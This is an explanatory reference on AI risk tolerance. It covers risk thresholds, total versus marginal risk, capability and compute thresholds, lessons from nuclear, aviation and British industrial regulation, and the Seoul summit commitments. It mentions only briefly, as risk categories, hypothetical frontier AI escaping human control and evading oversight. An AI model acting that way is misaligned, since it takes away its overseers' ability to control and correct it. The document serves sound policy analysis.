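# How governments state, or avoid stating, how much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable

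## What a government must say to state a risk tolerance

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, researchers and developers worry that these models could contribute to very large harm, for instance by helping terrorists make a biological weapon, automating attacks on power grids, or escaping human control. Catastrophic risk is the chance of such harm, though laws differ on how large the harm must be to count. Releasing the models means accepting some of this risk, because nobody can reduce it to zero. A government's or company's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept.

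A risk tolerance can exist without anyone writing it down. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says that AI developers set one implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is. Similarly, a government that allows a model onto its market has accepted whatever risk comes with it, even if no official could say how large that risk is.

Regulators of older industries often state how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on such limits to develop a vocabulary for AI. It defines an acceptance criterion as any rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For example, a government might allow a risk whenever the expected benefits outweigh it (a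 balancing test), or it might make developers keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable"). A risk threshold is a more explicit criterion that pairs a severity of harm with the highest acceptable probability of that harm.

### The parts of a risk threshold

Take an invented example, with arbitrary numbers:

> The use of frontier AI models must not raise the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 10,000 or more people, anywhere in the world, by more than 1 in 100,000. This limit applies to the combined effect of all frontier models on the market, with their safeguards in place, relative to a world without such models. If the estimated increase exceeds the limit, no developer may release a more capable model until the estimate is back within it.

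The rule has many clauses, and removing each one makes it fail in a different way.

If the limit applied to any 10,000 deaths, not only those from a biological attack, a developer would have to count deaths from bad medical advice spread across hundreds of millions of users, and perhaps deaths that follow from unemployment. The minimum legal test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the model, but Koessler and colleagues warn that this test includes a huge number of marginal cases. They suggest that a threshold could cover only harm that stems directly from developing, deploying or using the AI. That rule would include harm from criminal misuse but exclude harm to displaced workers.

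How strict a limit is also depends on which events it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of the three main hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. This raised the permitted total only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million. Similarly, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological attacks alone is less strict than the same limit for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control combined.

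A risk tolerance must state both a severity and a probability. Without the figure of 10,000 deaths, an attack that kills one person would count as much as an attack that kills a million. Without the probability, the rule becomes "models must not enable a biological attack that kills 10,000 people", which a developer can read in two ways. It might forbid any possibility of such an attack, in which case no capable model passes, since nobody can prove the attack impossible. Or it might forbid only a likely attack, in which case the developer decides what "likely" means. For example, xAI has defined catastrophic misuse as events with over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). That definition gives a severity but no probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored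 the safety policies of AI developers and found none that expressed a tolerance as severity and probability together.

A government could in principle state its risk tolerance in words instead of numbers. Koessler and colleagues allow for scales made of ranges ("1–5%") or categories ("unlikely", "severe"). But the categories need definitions, and Jackson and colleagues found that companies' cyber thresholds use "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without defining them.

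A government could also multiply severity by probability and limit the result, the expected harm. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths both equal one expected death, and few people would regard them as the same risk. Regulators who set limits on fatalities mostly keep severity and probability separate, with a different probability limit for each of several accident sizes.

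Nobody observes the probability directly, so one panel of experts might put the added risk at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 10,000, in which case the model passes on the first estimate and fails on the second. A government therefore also has to say whose estimate counts, or require a margin of safety. Koessler and colleagues think this margin should be larger for more consequential and irreversible harms.

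The words "yearly" and "together" affect how much risk the limit allows. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 for each release, and developers released forty models in a year at that limit, the year's risk could reach 1 in 2,500. If the limit were for each year, a decade at the limit would add up to about 1 in 10,000. If the rule didn't specify whether it applied per release or per year, a developer and a regulator could both claim to be applying it while disagreeing by a factor of forty about the risk allowed in a year. Twelve months is a convenient period because it matches the business cycle, but Koessler and colleagues note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a yearly count could miss harm that begins with this year's model.

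If a government limits the total risk from all models, someone has to decide which developer stops when the limit is reached. A limit on each model is easier to enforce but does not cap the total. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company no longer makes a unilateral promise to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to an acceptable level, because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. A government also has to define "model". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop of twenty-two experts, favors assessing whole systems, including the tools and interfaces around a model, because these change what the model can do.

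A government must also say how much total risk it accepts across kinds of harm. A model might stay just under separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, yet pose a combined risk the government would not accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that developers judge such risks one at a time and mostly leave out how to combine them.

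The phrase "anywhere in the world" specifies who bears the risk. Without it, a national regulator might count only its own residents, as US nuclear regulators count only people within 50 miles of a plant. An AI model's users and the people they harm can be anywhere. Specifying who bears the risk also includes specifying how the harm is distributed, which is why regulators elsewhere separate the risk to an individual from the risk that one event kills many people. If each of 50 million residents faces a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, the expected toll is fifty deaths a year. That could mean fifty unconnected fatal accidents a year or a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies at once. A limit on individual risk alone therefore cannot express a tolerance for catastrophe.

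Finally, the example's last sentence is the only one that obliges anyone to act. Jackson and colleagues hold that thresholds are only meaningful when they connect to decisions, such as halting development or restricting deployment. Koessler and colleagues list responses milder than a ban on release, such as requiring the developer to add safeguards and estimate the risk again, run deeper tests, or inform a regulator who can veto the release. Someone other than the developer probably has to check the estimate that triggers the response, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release.

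### Total, marginal and residual risk

In the example, the phrases "raise … by" and "with their safeguards in place" specify which risk the limit applies to. A small calculation shows how much this choice matters.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the expected harm from a given kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm done by each success. If the harm is fixed (an attack that kills at least 10,000 people), the first two numbers give the yearly risk. The figures below are invented, and larger than in the example above, to keep the arithmetic readable.

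| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One model, no safeguards | 20 | 3 in 10,000 | 6 in 1,000 |
| The same model, with safeguards | 15 | 2 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

Total risk is the yearly risk from all causes. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards, which here lower the total from 6 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the baseline, the risk that would exist without it. Here the model adds 5 in 1,000 before safeguards and 2 in 1,000 after them. Suppose a government sets a limit of 2.5 in 1,000 without saying which kind of risk it means. A developer who measures marginal risk after safeguards gets 2 in 1,000 and releases the model, but a regulator who measures total risk after safeguards gets 3 in 1,000 and would have blocked the release.

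Marginal risk has real attractions. It doesn't blame a model for attacks that would have happened anyway, and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that it is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to supply much data. Koessler and colleagues also prefer it where AI worsens an existing danger, provided that the increase is in absolute terms. (Their illustration: 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.)

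Whether a model meets a limit on added risk depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several in use: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Suppose five models are released one after another, and each adds 2 in 1,000 to the risk that existed just before its release. Each stays within the limit of 2.5 in 1,000, but together they raise the total risk from 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000. Against a fixed baseline without AI, the second model would have failed, because the first two together add 4 in 1,000. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially.

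*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no baseline risk to subtract, so all of the risk from the first such system counts as marginal risk.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

The probabilities in that table are invented. Real ones are hard to estimate, so developers and governments often set thresholds for something easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from two such substitutes.

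A capability threshold is an ability of a model that triggers safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A developer can test for something like this before release, and can make extra safeguards, or a pause, depend on the result. The test cannot show whether the risk is acceptable, because risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm and whether they can get access to the model. In the calculation above, ability mostly affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anterola and colleagues accordingly assign more risk to a model that anyone can download and modify than to the same model behind access controls. They also show that companies' thresholds differ. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks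 depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm, so one model could cross the first without crossing the second.

Koessler and colleagues recommend, for now, setting a risk threshold first and using it to help choose the capability threshold. With the table's figures, a limit of 2.5 in 1,000 on marginal risk allows a total risk of 3.5 in 1,000. If a model without safeguards would attract 20 attempts a year, it reaches the limit when each attempt has a 1.75 in 10,000 chance of success. The capability threshold is then set at the test result that experts associate with that chance. Because such estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the choice but not determine it, though it still helps explain why the capability threshold was set at that level.

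A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses 10^25 operations. Developers can forecast how much computation a model will use before training begins, which makes thresholds useful for finding models that deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them for that purpose and choosing safeguards based on later evaluations and risk assessments.

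Even as a filter, a compute threshold becomes less selective over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and presumably not all of them will be at the frontier. A threshold can also miss models it should catch. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that training models to reason has yielded large gains in ability for comparatively little computation, so a future model might stay well under a threshold and still be more capable than the models the threshold was meant to catch. A government can use a compute threshold to decide which developers to question, but the threshold doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

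### The checklist

A risk threshold can be complete and still express only a developer's tolerance. To express its own, a government must choose the threshold's values or at least adopt them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats the choice of an acceptable failure rate as a public decision that engineers cannot make on their own. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the companies.

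A government that has stated its risk tolerance in full has answered these questions, in numbers or in words that it defines:

1. Which harmful events count, and how directly must AI have caused them?
2. How severe must the harm be?
3. How probable may it be, and whose estimate decides?
4. Over what period, or for what activity, does that probability apply?
5. Does the limit apply to one model or to all models together?
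6. Whose risk counts, and does the limit protect individuals, society as a whole, or both?
7. Does the limit apply to total or marginal risk, against which baseline, and before or after safeguards?
8. What happens when the risk exceeds the limit, and who has the power to make it happen?

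## How acceptable risk is set for nuclear power, aviation and industrial sites

The agencies responsible for nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical sites have answered several of the questions on that checklist in numbers, though no regulator has answered all of them that way. Their experience shows where such numbers come from and what they can be used for.

### US nuclear power

For the first decades of civilian nuclear power, US law required "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left regulators to decide what that meant. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulators imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of protection. They did not estimate how much risk remained, and had no method for doing so until the Reactor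 Safety Study of 1975. That study used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of events (a pipe bursts, a pump fails, the containment building leaks) and combines their estimated probabilities.

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, drafted a set of limits in 1980. The NRC then held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, put proposed safety goals out for comment in 1982, and adopted a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial. During the trial, staff did not use the goals in licensing. They applied them to a few past decisions and found that the goals would mostly have led to the same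 results, although this depended on how staff treated uncertainty.

The final policy, of August 1986, has two goals in words. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives show whether plants meet them:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
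- For people within 10 miles (the trial version used 50), the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these into 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer. The background risks came from mortality statistics, but the 0.1% was a judgment. Many industry commenters wanted 1%, but the commissioners thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. They added that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant.

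Both objectives limit the risk to an individual rather than the size of a catastrophe. The ACRS pointed out during the trial that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people an accident affects. A plant beside a city could therefore meet it as easily as one beside a village. The committee's 1980 draft had included a limit on harm to society as a whole. It started from an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed limiting nuclear power to 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, with a goal of fewer than two. The 1986 policy kept the comparison with other energy sources but dropped the numbers. It also set no objective for contaminated land.

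The best-known American figure is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The NRC proposed this separately from the 0.1% rule in 1982, though people sometimes describe it as a consequence of that rule. The NRC left it out of the 1986 policy and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". It is appealing because engineers can estimate core damage without also predicting where the radiation would go and whom it would kill.

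The connection to the 0.1% rule came later, in the 1990s, when NRC staff used estimates from existing plants to work out how rare a large, early release of radiation had to be to meet the objective for prompt deaths. They arrived at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. In rough terms, if core damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years and containment then fails one time in ten, a large release occurs once in 100,000 reactor-years. A neighbor's yearly risk then stays within 1 in 2 million if such a release gives them at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying. In *Risk Metrics*, White reviews the derivations of the NRC's figures and finds that the ones standing in for the health objectives are significantly conservative.

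The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". Staff spent years on a definition and concluded that any they chose would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the 0.1% rule. In 1993 the commissioners let them stop, leaving "large" undefined.

The NRC requires nuclear plants to follow detailed rules on design, testing and operation, and uses its safety goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four other industries, overstates the goals' legal force when it says the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000. In 1990 the commissioners reviewed risk assessments from a sample of plants and found that the plants did better than the health objectives, but still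 considered the estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

### Whether the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed the goals

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The 1986 safety goals policy has so far stayed in place. The NRC's history, published that August, describes it as unchanged, and no title in the agency's list of reforms, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, mentions the safety goals. But the rules around the policy are changing in different directions.

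A new licensing route for advanced reactors, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. Applicants using it propose their own risk measures and targets, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's guide to the reforms. A draft of the rule would have set binding limits based on the 0.1% objectives. Edits published by the NRC deleted that clause on the ground that the goals apply to nuclear plants in general, not to particular ones. The NRC still has to accept what the applicant proposes. In August 2026 it published draft guidance on which measures and targets its staff would approve, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

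Another proposal would give numbers more weight. ACRS's advisory letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes a test for plant changes. A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to the frequency of core damage, and the total frequency would have to stay under 1 in 10,000. The proposal would also let applicants ignore accidents whose initial cause is rarer than 1 in a million per reactor-year, unless another rule covers them.

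US facilities must keep radiation exposure below fixed dose limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the US counterpart of ALARP. The NRC proposes to replace ALARA with specific protective steps that become stricter as doses approach the limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). This may change the government's risk tolerance more than any other reform, even though it leaves every limit unchanged. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. But it keeps the existing scientific model of radiation risk, under which risk rises with dose (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). A worker whose exposure rose from a tenth of the limit to half of it would therefore run more risk, and the facility would no longer have a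 general duty to prevent that.

### Aviation

The US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour comes from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document, as Koessler and colleagues note. The document is guidance on a binding regulation, which requires that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". The guidance defines that phrase with a number. Outsiders could object to the principle because federal regulations go through public comment, but engineers working with accident records chose the figure.

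European guidance for the equivalent rule explains how regulators arrived at the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. Large aircraft had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse than that. Since nobody could check the total until every system had been analysed, they assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

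The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. If a design had a thousand ways to fail catastrophically, each at the limit, the total would be one in a million per flight-hour, ten times what regulators intended. The limit also leaves out much of what causes crashes, such as pilot error.

Nobody can demonstrate such a figure through test flights, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to measure. If each of two independent control systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation depends heavily on the systems being independent, since one fire or software error could disable both. The FAA reviews the analysis before it certifies the design.

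### The United Kingdom's three regions

British regulators combine numerical limits with a duty to keep reducing risk. The limits came out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. The inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on what risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE issued a document on the subject in 1988, invited comments, and republished it in 1992 in light of the comments.

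For a member of the public, the resulting framework treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. As in America, the comparison was with risks people already ran. One in 10,000 was a tenth of the limit for workers, and about the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. In 2001, after consulting on a draft, HSE, the regulator, set out the same approach for all kinds of hazards in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

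What an operator has to show depends on where the risk falls, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains for sites that store or process large amounts of dangerous substances:

| Region | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Show, for this site, that further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth |
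| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow up-to-date codes and good practice |

ALARP differs from an ordinary balancing test in the word "grossly", which comes from a 1949 court case about a miner's death. The judges held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a new valve would prevent 0.1 expected deaths over the life of a site, and the government values preventing a death at £2 million. The valve is then worth £200,000. If it costs £300,000, it fails a balancing test, but under ALARP the operator probably has to install it, because one and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. British regulators have not fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so operators and inspectors argue it case by case. The NRC was more explicit in its 1983 trial policy, which valued each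 unit of radiation exposure averted at $1,000, but its 1986 policy dropped the figure.

The British limit of 1 in 10,000 is 200 times looser than the American objective of 1 in 2 million for prompt death, but the British figure is a maximum that no operator may exceed, while the American figure is a goal for the average person near a plant. Operators in Britain must still reduce risks that are already well below the limit, and the American goal is close to the level at which British regulators stop asking for a detailed case. Comparing published numbers across countries is therefore of little use without also comparing what regulators require above and below each number.

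### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk do not cap the number of people a single accident can kill, so HSE added a criterion for accidents with many deaths. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency at a site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from studies of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of oil, gas and chemical plants stood close to people's homes. Investigators estimated the risk to residents, and the government allowed the plants to continue operating after improvements. HSE then used the level of risk that society had tolerated there as a guide to what it would tolerate elsewhere.

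That gives one point. To judge an accident that might kill 10 people or 1,000, a regulator needs an F-N line, which gives the highest tolerable yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The simplest line through HSE's point makes frequency fall in proportion to the number of deaths:

F = 0.01 / N

With N = 50 this gives 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. At a site exactly on this line, accidents that kill between 50 and 100 people cause about 0.007 expected deaths a year, and so do accidents that kill between 5,000 and 10,000.

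Some regulators and advisers want large accidents to count for more than that. They divide by a higher power of N, which makes the line steeper when drawn on logarithmic scales. Squaring N and keeping HSE's point gives F = 0.5 / N²:

| Deaths (N or more) | F = 0.01 / N | F = 0.5 / N² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
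| 10,000 | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 200 million a year |

The Netherlands has used a squared line, F = 0.001 / N², as a guide for hazardous sites. The ACRS draft of 1980 was milder. To give operators a reason to reduce the potential for catastrophe, it raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so an accident killing 1,000 people counted as roughly 4,000 deaths. One argument for a steeper line is that a very large accident can also destroy a community or overwhelm hospitals. But a steep line can direct money towards preventing one improbable disaster when the same money would save more lives in smaller accidents.

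Plotting frequency against consequence is older than any of these rules. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested it for reactors in 1967, measuring consequence by the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of by deaths. The method has never determined where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. In 1981 two engineers at General Atomics, a reactor company, offered the NRC a choice between a "balanced" policy and an "emphasized" one. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the balanced policy allowed accidents that would cause 100 cancer deaths, while the emphasized policy allowed only those that would cause 0.1.

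### What carries over to frontier AI

These regulators set each new limit at or below a risk people already lived with, whether from other accidents, earlier aircraft or the plants on Canvey Island, rather than working it out from first principles. They also set these limits late. Behrens and Özcan observe that several industries got risk thresholds only after a prominent accident, and the NRC had been licensing reactors for years before it had a safety goal. To copy this method for frontier AI, a government would have to choose a comparison, and no familiar risk closely resembles, for example, that of a model helping someone start a pandemic.

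An AI regulator would also have less data for calculating risk. Reactor core damage was rare in 1986, but pumps and valves failed often enough for engineers to estimate its likelihood from the failure rates of components. Frontier models have no components with known failure rates, and Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. The difference is one of degree, because nuclear regulation also relied on judgment. When the ACRS recommended numerical goals in 1979, it conceded that many decisions would rest mainly on engineering judgment, but it thought even rough goals would give engineers something to measure their judgments against.

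Deliberate harm is harder to include in a risk threshold. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. It promised instead to do everything necessary to keep them very low. Misuse by terrorists and criminals is a large part of the catastrophic risk from AI, so a threshold that followed the nuclear example would omit much of the risk it was meant to limit.

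Geography also limits the harm that the older industries can cause. The people a reactor endangers live within a known distance of it, and an accident at a chemical site can kill only a limited number of people. Extending an F-N line to AI therefore means going far beyond the accidents HSE had in mind. A regulator can also inspect a plant for decades and order it to shut down, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them.

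Behrens and Özcan compared AI with four industries in which public agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the standard. For AI, they found mostly voluntary commitments, in which developers themselves describe the conditions that would make them act.

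## The 2024 Seoul pledge to set thresholds, and what most governments did next

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries said they would look for thresholds of severe risk from frontier AI. Sixteen AI companies had signed their own promise about thresholds the day before. The two texts commit their signatories to different things, though people often describe them as one pledge. The summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

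### What ministers and companies promised

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, includes the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They set a deadline of the next summit, due in France in February 2025, but promised only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" by then.

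*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies' text as reproduced by the policy database AGORA, is voluntary but more demanding. Each company agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds and, in the extreme, not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

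The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates signed the ministers' statement, but China did not. Chinese officials attended and joined the safety discussions, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release from the last day of the summit. But MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that China was not part of the agreements. One Chinese developer, Zhipu, was among the sixteen companies. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, along with the American firms Nvidia and Magic.

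### What the wording left open

The British press release says countries agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which is stronger than what the ministers signed. In the same release, Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

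In the invented calculation earlier, a model posed a yearly risk of 6 in 1,000 without safeguards and 3 in 1,000 with them. Suppose the ministers had agreed that risk becomes severe at 5 in 1,000. The model would have crossed that threshold, and its developer would have needed "appropriate" safeguards, but the threshold would not have shown whether the remaining 3 in 1,000 was acceptable. So even if the ministers had done everything they planned, they would have published a trigger for safeguards without stating how much risk they would tolerate.

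The companies promised to limit the risk that remains after safeguards, but each company chooses its own limit and makes its own estimate. They may define thresholds by "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" or other factors, so a company can keep the promise without stating a probability. A severe risk is intolerable unless the company mitigates it "adequately", but the company decides what is adequate, so this condition doesn't constrain it much either.

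The checklist from the start of this reference shows how much else the two texts left undecided:

| Question | Ministers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count? | Examples only: help with chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight | Each company decides |
| How severe? | "Severe", undefined | "Severe", undefined |
| How probable, and whose estimate? | No probability, no estimator | No probability required; the company's own assessment |
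| Over what period? | Not stated | Not stated |
| One model or all together? | Not stated | Each model or system separately |
| Whose risk? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Which kind of risk? | Before safeguards, no baseline | After safeguards, no baseline |
| What happens above the limit? | Not stated | The company stops |

Even the examples are narrow. The ministers mentioned help with weapons only for "non-state actors", which leaves out a government that uses a model to build a biological weapon, and they did not list cyberattacks.

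### The search for a method

The most substantial follow-up came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. In July 2024 it opened a public consultation, citing the Seoul pledge as one reason. In its announcement, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the OECD asked what kinds of threshold would be valuable and how governments or companies might set them. It also surveyed experts that autumn. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the consultation and the survey.

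Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). None of the statements proposed a level of acceptable risk, so the survey could show what kind of threshold experts wanted but not at what level they would set it.

The system they wanted looks much like the British one for industrial sites. They agreed there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (an average of 1.25) and a level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), with risks in between kept as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP (0.90). They also wanted separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

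They were less sure how to choose the numbers. Expert opinion, thresholds from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all got weak support, around 0.6. Basing thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving got none on average (−0.02). This is a little surprising, since British regulators partly justified their limit for the public by comparing it with the risk of dying in a road accident.

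The respondents were also reluctant to base deployment decisions on thresholds alone. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform these decisions (1.22) and that a model exceeding one should face closer scrutiny before release (1.49). But the average response was exactly zero for a strict rule against deploying such a model, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was similarly cautious with its safety goals.

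The experts opposed letting companies decide alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, letting governments decide alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people affected (1.08). Respondents from private companies slightly disagreed (−0.08) that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, while the other respondents agreed (0.70). This is weak evidence because only about a fifth of the sample came from the private sector, but it fits with developers' practice of publishing capability thresholds without stating the risk they are supposed to represent.

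The public consultation had 45 participants. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on probability and severity, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because they never asked participants whether thresholds were the right tool. Some people raised that question when the researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group in November 2024. According to the OECD's meeting summary (2025), participants thought thresholds suit risks that rise sharply past some point, giving speed limits as an example, but may not suit other risks.

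Experts at the same meeting separated two tasks that the Seoul texts treat as one: the empirical task of estimating how much risk a model poses and the normative task of deciding how much is tolerable. More research on evaluations can help with the estimate, but it can't determine what level of risk is tolerable. A survey of experts can't settle that either, unless a government adopts their recommendations.

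### From Paris to New Delhi

The ministers had given themselves until the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, held a session there on thresholds. They brought in people from the nuclear and aviation industries to talk with AI developers, researchers and the EU's AI Office.

Some participants worried that frontier AI is too new and too general for anyone to estimate its risks the way engineers do for aircraft. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it, although nuclear regulators adopted numerical goals only after years of operating experience. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgment behind it. According to the OECD's account, the organizers ended the session by inviting research on how to measure risk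 against thresholds, how to build consensus on them, and what should happen when a model crosses one. Nine months earlier, ministers had hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready by then.

The summit's official statement did not address thresholds. *Leaked*, a report by the AI news outlet Transformer on a draft from late January, pointed out that the draft contained no thresholds and no plan for developing them later. The draft merely noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits, as did the final version. The omission may have reflected the hosts' priorities. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

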